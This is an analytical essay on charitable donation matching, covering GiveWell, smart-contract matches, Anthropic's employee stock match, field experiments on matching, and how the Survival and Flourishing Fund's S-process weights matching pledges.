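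The last step makes it unlikely that GiveWell receives unclaimed money. The other steps are meant to establish that the funder would not have given the money anyway. GiveWell admitted that it could never be certain, and expected the problem to grow because regular donors might learn to wait for the next matching campaign before giving.

In the comments, the philosopher Richard Chappell raised a different problem: even a true match may not bring a real benefit if the matching donors would otherwise have given to a comparably effective organisation. GiveWell's checks concern *q*, but not *u*. GiveWell agreed with the general point and said it preferred not to draw money from charities as cost-effective as those it recommends. But even after talking to donors, it often found it hard to learn whether they would have given to another charity and how good that charity was.

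In *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), Kaufman criticised GiveWell for essentially taking the donors' word. He thought this fell below the standard GiveWell applies to charities, and that its supporters wouldn't realise how much weaker the vetting was. He proposed a test: turn away some of the matching funds offered, then check that the donors did not spend the money on anything similarly good. Kaufman showed GiveWell a draft, and it described to him the checks it was then using. They were better than he had guessed from its website but still, he thought, too weak to support the claim. He urged GiveWell to publish them. (His wife was on GiveWell's board; he said that she had no input.)

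Kaufman's test would measure what donors do when they can't fund the match, which is the right thing to measure. But GiveWell had only four matching funders in 2019, and it would be hard to learn much from turning one away. Anyone who knew about the test could also wait a year before giving the money elsewhere, and GiveWell would lose donations by running it. GiveWell's procedure seems good enough to support the modest claim that the matching money probably would not have reached its charities that year, but not the claim "double your impact".

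### Making the alternative worse on purpose

A funder can remove the doubt about *u* by arranging for unclaimed money to do little good. One reader of GiveWell's 2020 post suggested that matching donors put their money in an account held by a third party, who would send it to a charity agreed in advance, such as the United Way, if others failed to match it. A gift would count towards the match only to the extent that it exceeded the most its donor had given in any of the last three years.

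*A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that the funder lock cryptocurrency in a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically according to fixed rules. If someone matches the money in time, the contract sends it to the charity; otherwise, the money goes to an address from which no one can recover it.

The post explains when this is better than giving the money directly. Suppose the funder locks up $10,000 and needs one other donor to match it. The charity gets $20,000 if a match is found and nothing otherwise. If the other donor's money would not otherwise have gone to charity, the scheme beats a direct gift of $10,000 only when the chance of finding a match is above 50%. If half of that money would have done equal good elsewhere, a match adds only $15,000 of new value, and the chance must be above 67%.

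One of the replies showed how a funder could get round the contract. Take a funder who intends to give $20,000 in all and locks up $10,000:

- If others give $10,000, the contract releases its $10,000, and the funder sends the remaining $10,000 to the charity by another route. The charity gets $30,000.
- If nobody gives, the funder uses the remaining $10,000 to match the contract anonymously. The charity gets $20,000.

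The charity receives the funder's $20,000 either way, and the other donors add only their own money. The proposer agreed that this probably made the scheme unworkable, then suggested it might work if donors had to identify themselves. That would help a little, though the funder could still ask a friend to pay.

Even if nobody could cheat, destroying unclaimed money would raise the value of a donated dollar in the formula, from 1.14 to 1.70 in the first example, without making the donation accomplish any more. After a successful 1:1 match of $100, the charity has $200 whether the matching money would otherwise have gone to a decent charity or been destroyed. The donor's figure is higher only because the world would have been worse without the gift. The scheme does good overall only if the extra donations it attracts make up for the money it destroys when matches fail.

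This is why some people call such schemes extortion. Guy Srinivasan had put up part of a match for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and had said he would spend any leftover money on partying. He told GiveWell's readers that he had a lingering feeling that this was "somewhat like extortion", though he wasn't sure. Karnofsky thought it did sound like extortion, and preferred to commit to ignoring such offers. If enough donors did so, he argued, Srinivasan would have no reason to threaten a party and would give the money unconditionally. Kaufman, who had asked GiveWell for proof that its matches were true, likewise thought it would probably be worse if GiveWell really had a pool of money that would otherwise go to waste, because he didn't want to encourage funders to gain leverage by threatening to spend badly.

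The charge depends on what the funder would have done if there had been no other donors to influence. If Srinivasan would really have spent the money on parties, he was making an offer. He owed the Singularity Institute nothing, and his condition gave it a chance at money it would not otherwise have had. If he would have donated the money anyway, he put at risk something the institute was going to receive, in order to make other people give. That is close enough to a threat for the charge to hold, even though he gained nothing from it. The charge therefore applies to a smart contract set up by a committed supporter of a charity, but not to a company that matches its employees' gifts and would otherwise keep the money, although *u* may be equally low in both cases.

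Refusing to respond to a match also protects donors only if the funder expects the refusal, because a funder who foresaw it would have given the money directly. Once a contract makes the money conditional on matching donations, a donor who refuses on principle lets that money go to waste.

### Anthropic's match for its employees

Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charities of their choice, and its match is far larger than any other in AI safety. The company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half the staff take part, based on plan documents filed with the offering. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees.

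The news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the company would match it with about $53 billion. That is 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching shares, an average ratio of about 2.3:1. If the company matches each pledged share with either three shares or one, about 65% of the pledged shares qualify for the higher ratio, and they account for about 85% of the matching shares. The matching total is consistent with UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, which says the company had reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September.

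Anthropic matches in shares, so a change in the share price changes the dollar amounts but not the ratio. At the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November, the pledges were worth about $21 billion and the match about $49 billion. The company pays in Class N stock, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that this stock has no ordinary voting rights but otherwise has the same rights as the shares sold to the public, and that it generally converts into those shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

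For an employee deciding whether to pledge one more share, *q* is probably close to 1, since there is no sign that colleagues are competing for a fixed pool. It is harder to say how the matching money would otherwise have been used. If Anthropic would not have issued the matching shares, every existing stockholder would own a slightly larger part of the company. Some of that gain would go to charity anyway. The company has put 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund, and the co-founders' charitable pledges cover another 7% or 8%, though the S-1 calls them "voluntary, revocable". So about an eighth of each matching dollar might have gone to good causes without the match. If those causes are as good as the employee's charity and the rest of the money does no comparable good, *u* is about 0.125. A pledged dollar is then worth about 3.6 at 3:1 and 1.9 at 1:1. The figures would be lower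 if Anthropic would otherwise have put the shares into the Public Benefit Fund and the fund spent them well.

A match this large is a strong reason to give more, and sooner. At 3:1, an employee gives up $25 of stock to send $100 to charity. Someone who plans to give after leaving the company would need the shares to quadruple in value to do as much without the match. The match is a much weaker reason to choose one charity over another. Suppose charity A does 1 unit of good per dollar and charity B does 0.5:

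| | Dollar to A | Dollar to B |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3:1 match for either charity | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 3:1 match for B only | 1.0 | 1.6 |

If the company matches gifts to either charity, A stays ahead and the gap widens, because the company's money goes to whichever charity the employee chooses. If it matches only gifts to B, B moves ahead. The only complication is the size of the gift. A $1 million pledge matched at 3:1 brings a charity $4 million, and a small organisation may not be able to use the fourth million as well as the first.

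Employees also don't have to choose a charity when they pledge. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and they can then put them in a donor-advised fund, which has no annual payout requirement. Employees may also have a reason to pledge more that is unrelated to charity, which is to gain a say in how the company is run. The S-1 describes Class E stock, which gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on certain limited matters. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, those votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged.

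These ratios do not apply to donors outside the company. If a teacher gives $100 to an AI safety organisation that also receives stock from Anthropic employees, Anthropic adds nothing, and the gift is worth whatever the organisation can do with $100. The organisation would mislead the teacher by saying that donations to it attract a 3:1 match, although it can truthfully tell a long-serving Anthropic employee that it will receive four shares in total for each one they pledge.

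## Whether matching offers make other people give more

The comparison between MIRI's match and a plain grant left out any donations that people made only because of the match. Attracting such donations is the usual reason for offering a match.

Economists test whether a matching offer makes people give more by randomly assigning them different versions of the same fundraising letter. Since only chance decides who gets which version, a difference in giving too large to be luck must come from the wording.

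### Letters to 50,000 past donors

Karlan and List ran the best-known test, reported in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). In August 2005 they worked with a liberal American civil liberties organisation that was writing to 50,083 past donors, leaving out anyone who had given it more than $1,000. A third of the donors got an ordinary appeal about Supreme Court nominations. The rest got the same appeal plus an announcement that a fellow member would match their gifts. Karlan and List varied the match ratio (1:1, 2:1 or 3:1) and the cap ($25,000, $50,000, $100,000 or not stated).

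Within a month, 1.8% of people who received the ordinary letter had given, compared with 2.2% of those offered a match. The average gift was $45.54 without a match and $43.87 with one. Not counting the matching money, donations per letter were 19% higher with a match, at 97 cents compared with 81. The size of the cap made no clear difference.

| Match ratio | Donated per letter | Rise over no match | Received per letter, with match | Extra donations per matching dollar |
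|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | $0.81 | | $0.81 | |
| 1:1 | $0.94 | 15% | $1.87 | $0.13 |
| 2:1 | $1.03 | 26% | $3.08 | $0.10 |
| 3:1 | $0.94 | 15% | $3.75 | $0.04 |

A 3:1 match brought in no more from donors than a 1:1 match, although it cost the matching funder three times as much. The last column gives the funder's leverage, which was 13 cents of new donations per matching dollar at 1:1 and only 4 cents at 3:1. Fundraising consultants had long advised that richer matches are more attractive, and Karlan and List wrote that their result "directly refutes" the practice. That is a little strong, because their margin of error would allow a 3:1 match to raise about a quarter more than a 1:1 match, or a quarter less. But a funder who triples the ratio needs a much larger increase than that to get the same leverage.

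The often-cited 19% figure is also uncertain. The rise in the number of donors is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the amounts people gave varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the rise in money given runs from about −1% to 39%.

Nearly all of the effect came from "red" states, those that George W. Bush had won in 2004. There, donations per letter rose from 69 cents to $1.06, or 55%. In "blue" states they stayed at about 90 cents. The politics of a donor's county made no difference, and income, education and past giving did not explain the gap. Karlan and List suggest that liberals living in conservative states may have a stronger sense of belonging to a group, and that a matching offer from a fellow member reminds them of it, but they could not test this. Because the gap is unexplained, it may not appear in another experiment. It does show that an average can combine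 a large effect on some donors with no effect on others.

### Three ways to measure the effect

People who say that a match "raised more money" can mean any of three things.

Excluding the match, donations in the 1:1 group rose by 15%. This figure shows whether the match changed anyone's behaviour because it counts only what other people gave.

In the same group, the amount the charity received, including the match, rose from $0.81 to $1.87 per letter, or 130%, but most of the increase was the matching funder's own money. A 1:1 match would have doubled the total even if the offer had not changed what donors gave. Comparing this year's matched total with last year's unmatched one will therefore make matching appear to work whether or not it led donors to give more.

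Later donations show whether a match raises new money or only leads people to give sooner. Karlan and List counted gifts for one month, but the organisation wrote to its donors eight to ten times a year. If the match led someone to give in August what they would have given after the October letter, the experiment would have recorded a gain even though the charity received no more in total.

A percentage rise in donations is also easy to misread as the share of donations that the match caused. Suppose a charity would raise $100,000 without a match and raises $119,000 with one. The match caused $19,000 of the $119,000, which is 16%. In general, if donations rise by a fraction *x*, the share caused by the offer is

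*x*/(1 + *x*).

| Rise in donations | Share that the offer caused |
|---|---|
| 15% | 13% |
| 19% | 16% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% |

So after a rise of 19%, about 84% of the money that was matched would have been given anyway. This share is separate from the trigger probability, *q*. A match can cause few donations even if every donation triggers matching money, and the reverse is also possible.

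In this example, a 1:1 match costs the funder $119,000, and the charity receives $238,000. If the funder had instead given the $119,000 outright and donors had given their usual $100,000, the charity would have received $219,000, which is $19,000 less. But this assumes that a plain grant would not have changed how much other donors gave.

### Announcing a large gift without a match

Unlike the ordinary letter, Karlan and List's matching letters offered a match and also revealed that somebody was prepared to give a large sum, so the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

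*Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (Rondeau and List, 2008) reports an experiment with 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club's British Columbia branch, split into four equal groups. The club wrote to ask them for money to expand its environmental teaching in schools, and promised to refund donations if the appeal fell short of its target.

| Letter | Target | Donors | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
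| No large gift | $5,000 | 30 | $1,375 |
| $2,500 already given (a "challenge gift") | $5,000 | 37 | $1,620 |
| First $2,500 matched 1:1 | $5,000 | 36 | $1,235 |
| No large gift | $2,500 | 34 | $945 |

Rondeau and List concluded that challenge gifts increase donations and that matches do not. The totals are in the order that this would predict, but each comes from fewer than 40 people, and they acknowledge that the difference between the challenge gift and the match could be noise. The gap between those two groups was only $385, so one donor could have changed it. They left out a $400 gift to the challenge group because the donor had withdrawn the cheque as a mistake.

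Their firmest result comes from comparing the challenge letter with the letter in the last row. Both asked donors for $2,500, but the average gift was $44 when the letter announced that another $2,500 had already been given and $28 when it did not. However, the challenge letter also described a more expensive project. People who got the $5,000 letter with no large gift gave $46 on average, so the bigger target alone could explain the difference.

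*Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) reports a much larger experiment that gives clearer evidence. Huck and Rasul worked with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich, which in June 2006 was raising money for a project that introduces disadvantaged children to opera. About 15,000 recent ticket buyers each received one of four letters. One did not mention a large donor. Another said that a donor had already pledged €60,000 and that the project needed more. The other two said that the same donor would add either 50 cents or €1 to each euro donated, giving up to €60,000 in total.

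| Letter | Share who gave | Average gift | Donated per letter | Received per letter, with match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large donor | 3.7% | €74 | €2.79 | €2.79 |
| €60,000 gift announced | 3.5% | €132 | €4.62 | €4.62 |
| 0.5:1 match | 4.2% | €101 | €4.21 | €6.30 |
| 1:1 match | 4.2% | €92 | €3.85 | €7.70 |

In Huck and Rasul's experiment, announcing the gift without a match raised donations per letter by 66%, while offering a 1:1 match raised them by 38%. If they had sent only the first and last letters, as Karlan and List in effect did, they would have found only the 38% increase. Compared with the announcement alone, the match reduced donations by about 17%. Slightly more people gave, though this could be chance, and the average gift was about €40 smaller, a difference of a little over twice the standard error. Huck and Rasul describe this as partial crowding out, meaning that people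 used the match to get more for the project while spending less themselves.

The last column seems to favour matching, but it leaves out the €60,000 that the opera receives in any case when the gift is unconditional. Suppose the opera had sent all 15,000 people the same letter:

- With the gift announced, donors give about €69,000 and the opera has €129,000 in all.
- With the 1:1 match, donors give about €58,000, the large donor adds the same again, and the opera has about €116,000.
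- With no large donor, the opera has about €42,000.

A charity should therefore prefer an unconditional gift, but if the donor insists on a match, accepting it is far better than getting nothing.

One objection to the comparison is that the large donor looked more committed in the announcement, where he promised €60,000 outright, than in the matches, where he promised only "up to" €60,000. Huck and Rasul reply that he would then have looked least committed in the 0.5:1 match, where other people had to give €120,000 for him to give the full sum, yet people gave more in response to that letter than to the 1:1 match. The reply is weak because the difference between those two letters could easily be due to chance. The objection may not matter much to a charity, though, because every match has conditions, and if they make a funder look less committed, that is a drawback of matching.

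Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2013), in *Comparing charitable fundraising schemes*, compared more ways of using the opera's large gift and again found that announcing it brought in the most from other people. If the donor insists on a match, they recommend one that does not add the same amount to every euro. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary on Steffen Huck's website, suggests matching only gifts above a threshold, perhaps one set just above what each person gave last time. It also reports that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, an exception it attributes to poor donors being much more sensitive to price.

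Studies of tax relief, which also lowers the cost of giving, are broadly consistent with the opera results. Huck and Rasul cite a meta-analysis by Peloza and Steel of 69 such studies, nearly all from the United States. On average, a 1% fall in the cost of giving a dollar was associated with a rise of about 1.1% in the amount charities received. If the rise were exactly 1%, donors would give up the same amount as before and the government would supply the whole increase. So tax relief, too, seems to raise charities' income much more than it raises the amount donors give up. But tax relief usually covers gifts to many charities and lasts for years, so it is only a loose guide to a month-long match for one organisation.

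Huck and Rasul suggest several reasons why charities still use matches. Charities compete for large donors and may have to offer them a match. A large donor who is unsure about a project may want to see whether others will support it. Most charities try only one fundraising method, so they don't find out that another would have worked better.

### The match as a signal

If the ratio hardly matters, the main explanation for why a match would increase giving is that it gives donors information about the charity. Most donors cannot easily judge a charity's work. When they learn that someone is willing to put up a large sum, they may conclude that this person has looked into the charity and thinks well of it, or that the charity particularly needs money now. They can infer this as easily from a 1:1 match as from a 3:1 match. They can also infer it from an unconditional gift, perhaps more easily,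 because the giver is not waiting to see what others do.

If this is right, the funder's identity should matter. Karlan and List tested this in a later experiment with an international development charity, reported in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (2012). They found that a match raised more when the letter named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the funder than when the funder was anonymous. The effect was strongest among people who had already given to other poverty charities that the foundation supports. In a second experiment, described in a 2014 draft, the named match also raised more than no match.

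Rondeau and List's laboratory experiment supports the same conclusion. They gave 240 students $12 each and put them in groups of six, where each student could keep the money or contribute to a fund that paid everyone if it reached a target. Each student knew exactly how much a successful fund would pay them, so they could learn nothing about its value from a large outside gift. On average they contributed $7.53 with no outside gift, $6.84 with a challenge gift and $5.76 with a match. Outside money did not raise contributions when it carried no information, and a match lowered them. The students may have given less because the outside money left less to raise.

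Signalling explains more of the results than any alternative, though Karlan and List do not claim to have ruled out the alternatives in the Gates experiment. Some people give for the satisfaction of having contributed, which economists call "warm glow" and which depends on their own gift rather than on what the funder adds. That would explain why the match ratio doesn't matter, but not why people gave so much more when the opera announced its large gift. Donors may also disbelieve the offer, though respondents to Ben Kuhn's small survey mostly believed matching offers.

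It also weakens the case for making a grant conditional because, as one of Karnofsky's colleagues at GiveWell pointed out, donors learn just as much about the funder's opinion from a large, unconditional public gift.

### Giving after the match ends

Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, followed the same University of Zurich students for several years. Each semester, they could give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for students in financial difficulty, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, both or neither. For one semester in 2002, Meier offered a random group a match of 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both funds. He compared 532 of these students with 10,847 others over the three semesters before the match and the three after it.

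During the match, 67.9% of the students offered it gave to both funds, compared with 66.4% of the other students. That difference could be due to chance. But the matched group had started out slightly less generous, and its rate of giving to both funds rose by 4.4 percentage points from the previous semester relative to the other students' rate.

The gain did not last. Over the next three semesters, the matched group gave an average of 7.85 francs a semester and the others gave 8.20. Some students who had switched from one fund to both during the match stopped giving afterwards instead of going back to one.

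Meier concludes that matching can undermine people's willingness to give. The evidence that it reduced the amount given is weak, because about half of the 0.35-franc gap already existed before the match. When he compares each student with their own earlier giving, the fall is about 0.18 francs and could easily be due to chance. Over the whole period, including the match itself, the effect on donations is close to zero. The rise in the share of students who gave nothing is better supported, although most of it came in the first semester after the match.

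The students do not seem to have been just moving their donations forward. Those who had always given the full 12 francs could not give more during the match, yet in the next semester they gave 10.6 francs on average, compared with 11.1 for similar students who had not been offered a match. The students offered the match may have come to see an unmatched gift as a poor deal, or resented being offered an incentive for something they already did willingly.

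In the Gates experiment, by contrast, Karlan and List found that the effect of naming the foundation persisted after the matching period. The signalling explanation could reconcile the two results. A temporary discount ends with the match, but a donor who has learned that a respected funder supports a charity still knows it afterwards. Meier's matching donor was anonymous, and his students already knew the two funds well, having decided whether to give to them nearly 11 times on average.

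### What this implies for AI safety donors

None of these experiments involved donors to AI safety organisations, who differ a good deal from the participants. Karlan and List's donors gave about $44 each, while the roughly 350 donors to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser gave an average of more than $5,000. Karlan and List would have excluded many of the MIRI donors because their past gifts were too large. The match in Karlan and List's experiment also worked better on people whose earlier gifts were below the median of $35 than on larger donors.

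Many AI safety donors are well informed, which could make a match either less or more effective. They may already know what the large funders think of an organisation. SFF publishes its recommendations, so a plain grant from it carries much the same signal as a match. But donors who estimate their chance of triggering a match may respond to its terms far more than the civil liberties donors did. If they think unclaimed money will be withheld, a 3:1 offer could increase their giving much more than a 1:1 offer would.

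For illustration, suppose the 19% rise did apply to MIRI. The match would have caused 16% of the $1.8 million that donors gave, or about $288,000, which is about 18 cents for each dollar SFF paid. Compared with a hypothetical plain grant of $1.4 million, the match would have left MIRI about $495,000 better off instead of $207,000. But if donors would have responded just as well to news of the plain grant, the advantage would fall back to $207,000, and if they would have responded better, as the operagoers did, it would be smaller still. We can't tell from MIRI's surge of donations in the last week of December, because nobody knows how much of it would have come then anyway.

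The experiments also counted only gifts to the charity that sent the letters, so they don't show whether the extra money came from other charities. That may matter little for a civil liberties group with tens of thousands of supporters, but AI safety donors often choose among a few organisations, and a match that attracts money to one may take it from another. SFF could then be right to assume that a pledge will bring an organisation outside money, even if the field as a whole gains little.

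A single very large donor's response is even harder to predict from these results. Someone considering a $1 million gift could use up most of a match like MIRI's on their own, and can ask the matching funder what would happen to the matching money if they didn't give.

An AI safety organisation that had both a matching grant and a plain grant could run its own test by telling half its supporters about the match and the other half about the plain grant. It would probably learn little from one fundraiser. If 350 donors gave $1.8 million in total and the match raised giving by 19%, the two halves would differ by about $156,000. Three $50,000 donors assigned by chance to the same half could produce nearly as large a gap.

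## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides its matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives applicants more weight in its grant rounds if they agree to take some of their money as a match. In its grant procedure, the S-process, SFF calculates the extra weight by assuming that a match brings in outside money, an assumption the experiments support only weakly.

### The S-process

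The S stands for "simulation". A round runs roughly like this:

1. Organisations apply, and SFF recruits a group of evaluators, whom it calls recommenders.
2. Each evaluator draws a marginal value function for each applicant, a curve showing how the value of the next dollar falls as the grant grows.
3. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which settle how much money each of them directs.
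5. The evaluators take turns, in software, to give a small sum to whichever applicant's next dollar they value most, counting what the others have already given it.
6. The funder looks at the result and makes final adjustments.

Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to organisation X at 10 and the first dollar to organisation Y at 6, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000 for both. If she has $80,000 to direct and nobody else funds either one, her first $40,000 goes to X, whose next dollar is then also worth 6. She splits the rest so that the next dollar remains equally valuable at both, and finishes with $55,000 for X and $25,000 for Y, when the next dollar is worth 4.5 at either.

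The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it designed the process to favour things that at least one evaluator is excited about, so an applicant does not need wide support. In 2025 the research organisation PIBBSS got $1,002,000 from the three evaluators on SFF's Freedom Track, which focused on AI and concentrations of power, and only $12,000 from the six on its Main Track. Evaluators who object can only put their objection on record. The company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 although at least two evaluators publicly disendorsed it.

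The funder's choices matter as much as the evaluators'. SFF had expected the Freedom Track evaluators to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million. Jaan Tallinn also let the whole round grow to $34.33 million, from an estimated $10 million to $20 million. He could still make grants that the process had not endorsed.

The curves remain useful to other donors after SFF has allocated its own money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the results of rerunning the allocation with larger budgets to show where more money would go. With another $15 million, METR would have received an additional $1.21 million, more than twice its original recommendation of $548,000. MIRI would have received only $160,000 more, on top of $1,607,000. A donor using these figures would have favoured METR, despite MIRI's larger pledge.

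### What an applicant asks for

An applicant that wants a Matching Pledge chooses a match ratio, a deadline, and a target for outside donations. It can also name donors whose gifts should not count. It also chooses a baseline, *S*, the amount it wants as an ordinary grant before any of its money becomes conditional. The largest pledge it can receive, *M*, is the target multiplied by the match ratio.

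The first *S* dollars of an SFF recommendation are an ordinary grant, the next *M* dollars are a matching pledge, and anything above *S* + *M* is an ordinary grant again. SFF gives the example of an imaginary "Beta Institute", which asks for a baseline of $35,000 and a 2:1 match on $50,000 of donations, so *S* is $35,000 and *M* is $100,000.

| Total recommendation | Ordinary grant | Matching Pledge | Donations needed to claim it all |
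|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The baseline protects an organisation that can't afford a failed fundraiser. If Beta had set its baseline at $250,000, no recommendation in the table would have included a pledge.

The deadline for a matching pledge can be the end of the year in which SFF announces it, or the end of March, June or September in the following year. An earlier deadline gives donors more reason to hurry but leaves the organisation less time to find them.

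### The leverage multiplier

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its extra weight for matched applicants in six steps:

1. Work out what each organisation would receive if there were no matching.
2. Use the evaluators' curves to find the value of that money.
3. Find the expected value again, this time including the outside donations attributed to the pledge, and allowing for the share of the pledge that the organisation is likely to claim.
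4. Divide the third step's value by the second's. The result is the "leverage multiplier", which is 1 for an organisation without a pledge.
5. Multiply every evaluator's curve for the organisation by its leverage multiplier.
6. Run the allocation again with the new curves.

For an invented example, let the total value of giving an organisation *x* thousand dollars be

V(*x*) = *x* − *x*²/800.

The next $1,000 is then worth about 1 − *x*/400, which is 1 at the start, 0.75 once the organisation has $100,000, and 0 once it has $400,000.

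Suppose the first step gives this organisation $100,000. An ordinary grant of that size is worth V(100) = 87.5. If the money is instead a 1:1 pledge and donors fill it, the organisation receives $200,000, which is worth V(200) = 150. The leverage multiplier is 150/87.5, or 1.71. At 4:1, donors need to give only $25,000 to claim the full pledge, so the organisation receives $125,000 and the multiplier is V(125)/V(100), or 1.21.

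| Match ratio | Donations needed | Multiplier if donors fill the pledge | Share claimed at which the multiplier is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | $25,000 | 1.21 | 80% |
| 1:1 | $100,000 | 1.71 | 50% |
| 0.25:1 | $400,000 | 2.29 | 20% |

(In the last row, the organisation ends up with $500,000 but can use only $400,000 of it.)

A low ratio therefore earns more weight, provided that donors give enough to claim the pledge. The last column shows what happens if they don't. An organisation that claims half of a 1:1 pledge gets $50,000 from donors and $50,000 from SFF, so it is no better off than with an ordinary grant of $100,000. If SFF expects an organisation to claim less than half, the formula should give it less weight than if it hadn't asked for a match, although SFF tells applicants that opting in will give them more. A baseline brings the multiplier closer to 1. If the first $50,000 were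 an ordinary grant and only the second $50,000 were a 1:1 pledge, the multiplier would be V(150)/V(100), or 1.39.

The fifth step seems flawed, at least as SFF outlines it. The multiplier is an average over the whole grant, but SFF applies it to every dollar on the curve, including the last. For example, suppose two organisations, A and B, both have the curve above and share $200,000 of SFF's money. A asks for all of its share as a 1:1 match and can find donors to fill whatever pledge it gets. B asks for an ordinary grant.

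| How SFF splits its $200,000 | A has, with donations | B has | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 each | $200,000 | $100,000 | 237.5 |
| By the multiplier: $179,000 to A, $21,000 to B | $358,000 | $21,000 | 218 |
| The best split: $120,000 to A, $80,000 to B | $240,000 | $80,000 | 240 |

A's match justifies giving it a little more than B, but the multiplier almost eliminates B's grant and leaves the two of them worse off than an equal split would. Each dollar A gets brings in another dollar, which is a reason to give it more, but the donations also reduce its need for the next one. A single multiplier accounts for the first effect but largely misses the second. SFF calls its description an outline that may change, and the funder can correct a result like this by hand. B would also lose less if the total were allowed to grow, as it did in 2025.

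### Donations that would have come anyway

The multiplier of 1.71 is correct only if the pledge caused all $100,000 of the outside donations. If donors would have given $80,000 of that without the pledge, the organisation starts from V(80) = 72. The pledge then adds V(200) − 72, or 78, while an ordinary grant of $100,000 would add V(180) − 72, or 67.5. The pledge therefore adds 1.16 times as much value as the grant.

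| Donations that would have come anyway | Value added by the pledge | Value added by an ordinary grant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 150 | 87.5 | 1.71 |
| $50,000 | 103 | 75 | 1.38 |
| $80,000 | 78 | 67.5 | 1.16 |
| $100,000 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.00 |

In Karlan and List's experiment, a 1:1 match brought in 13 cents of new donations for each matching dollar. At that rate, the ratio here would be 1.10. In its outline, SFF mentions an allowance for pledges that organisations fail to claim, but none for donations they would have received anyway. Its rules make such donations likely, since a gift counts even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or never knew about the pledge.

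A match can also draw donations away from other organisations. Suppose the pledge causes all $100,000 in donations, but the donors would otherwise have given the money to similar groups where each dollar was worth 0.75. The field gains 150 from the pledge and loses 75 elsewhere, so the net gain is 75, less than the 87.5 from an ordinary grant. For a match to beat a grant here, the outside money has to come mostly from people who would have spent it on something less useful.

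An evaluator who suspects that an applicant's donors were already committed could draw a lower curve, and the applicant could exclude those donors itself. But excluding them makes the applicant's pledge harder to claim and may lower its multiplier.

### The pledges of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $24.62 million in ordinary grants and $9.71 million in funding that depended on matching, which was 28% of the total. SFF lists the matched money as 29 pledges, apart from $0.88 million of speculation grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 organisations, about three times the number of pledges, and classes 86% of the round's money as going to AI.

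| Match ratio | Pledges | Pledged | Donations needed to claim it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25:1 | 4 | $2.27M | $9.09M |
| 0.75:1 | 1 | $0.21M | $0.27M |
| 1:1 | 22 | $5.78M | $5.78M |
| 1.5:1 | 1 | $0.31M | $0.20M |
| 3:1 | 1 | $0.27M | $0.09M |
| All | 29 | $8.83M | $15.4M |

Recipients needed $15.4 million from other donors to claim their matching pledges in full. FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project accounted for nearly 60% of that amount, and each had a listed matching ratio of 0.25:1.

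A ratio that low would be risky for a small group, but may have been an easy choice for FAR.AI. It needed about $2.9 million of eligible donations by 30 September 2026 to claim its $719,000. It has announced more than $30 million of commitments from 2025, and less than a tenth of that could have filled the match if it arrived in the right period from eligible sources. SFF's list does not show which donors each recipient excluded, and FAR.AI may have ruled out its largest ones. If it didn't, the pledge may have caused hardly any new giving, despite having one of the highest theoretical multipliers.

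Recipients took a good deal of risk in other ways. SFF recommended only a pledge, apart from a speculation grant, for 12 of the 29, including METR, MIRI and PIBBSS. Recipients were more cautious about deadlines. Eleven chose the latest, at the end of September 2026, and only four, including MIRI, chose the earliest.

SFF kept the programme for 2026 with the same stated goals, but the round was much larger. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $14 million to $28 million for the main round, less than half of what the evaluators eventually recommended.

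Dustin Moskovitz's arrival as a second funder could change which donations count, because SFF does not match money that comes directly or indirectly from a round's funders. In 2025 organisations could claim their pledges with grants from Coefficient Giving, most of whose money comes from Moskovitz and his wife. If SFF applied the same rule in 2026, those grants would no longer qualify. Pledges would be harder to claim, but the donations used to claim them would be more likely to come from new sources.

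### SFF's other reasons for matching

Several of SFF's stated reasons for offering pledges do not depend on the multiplier. One is to defer, to some extent, to other donors about how much an organisation should receive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that each evaluator in the 2026 round was expected to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications. That is about nine minutes per application, including meetings. He often spent far longer than 30 hours and still felt badly short of time. A donor who has followed one organisation for years may well know things about it that an evaluator cannot learn in nine minutes.

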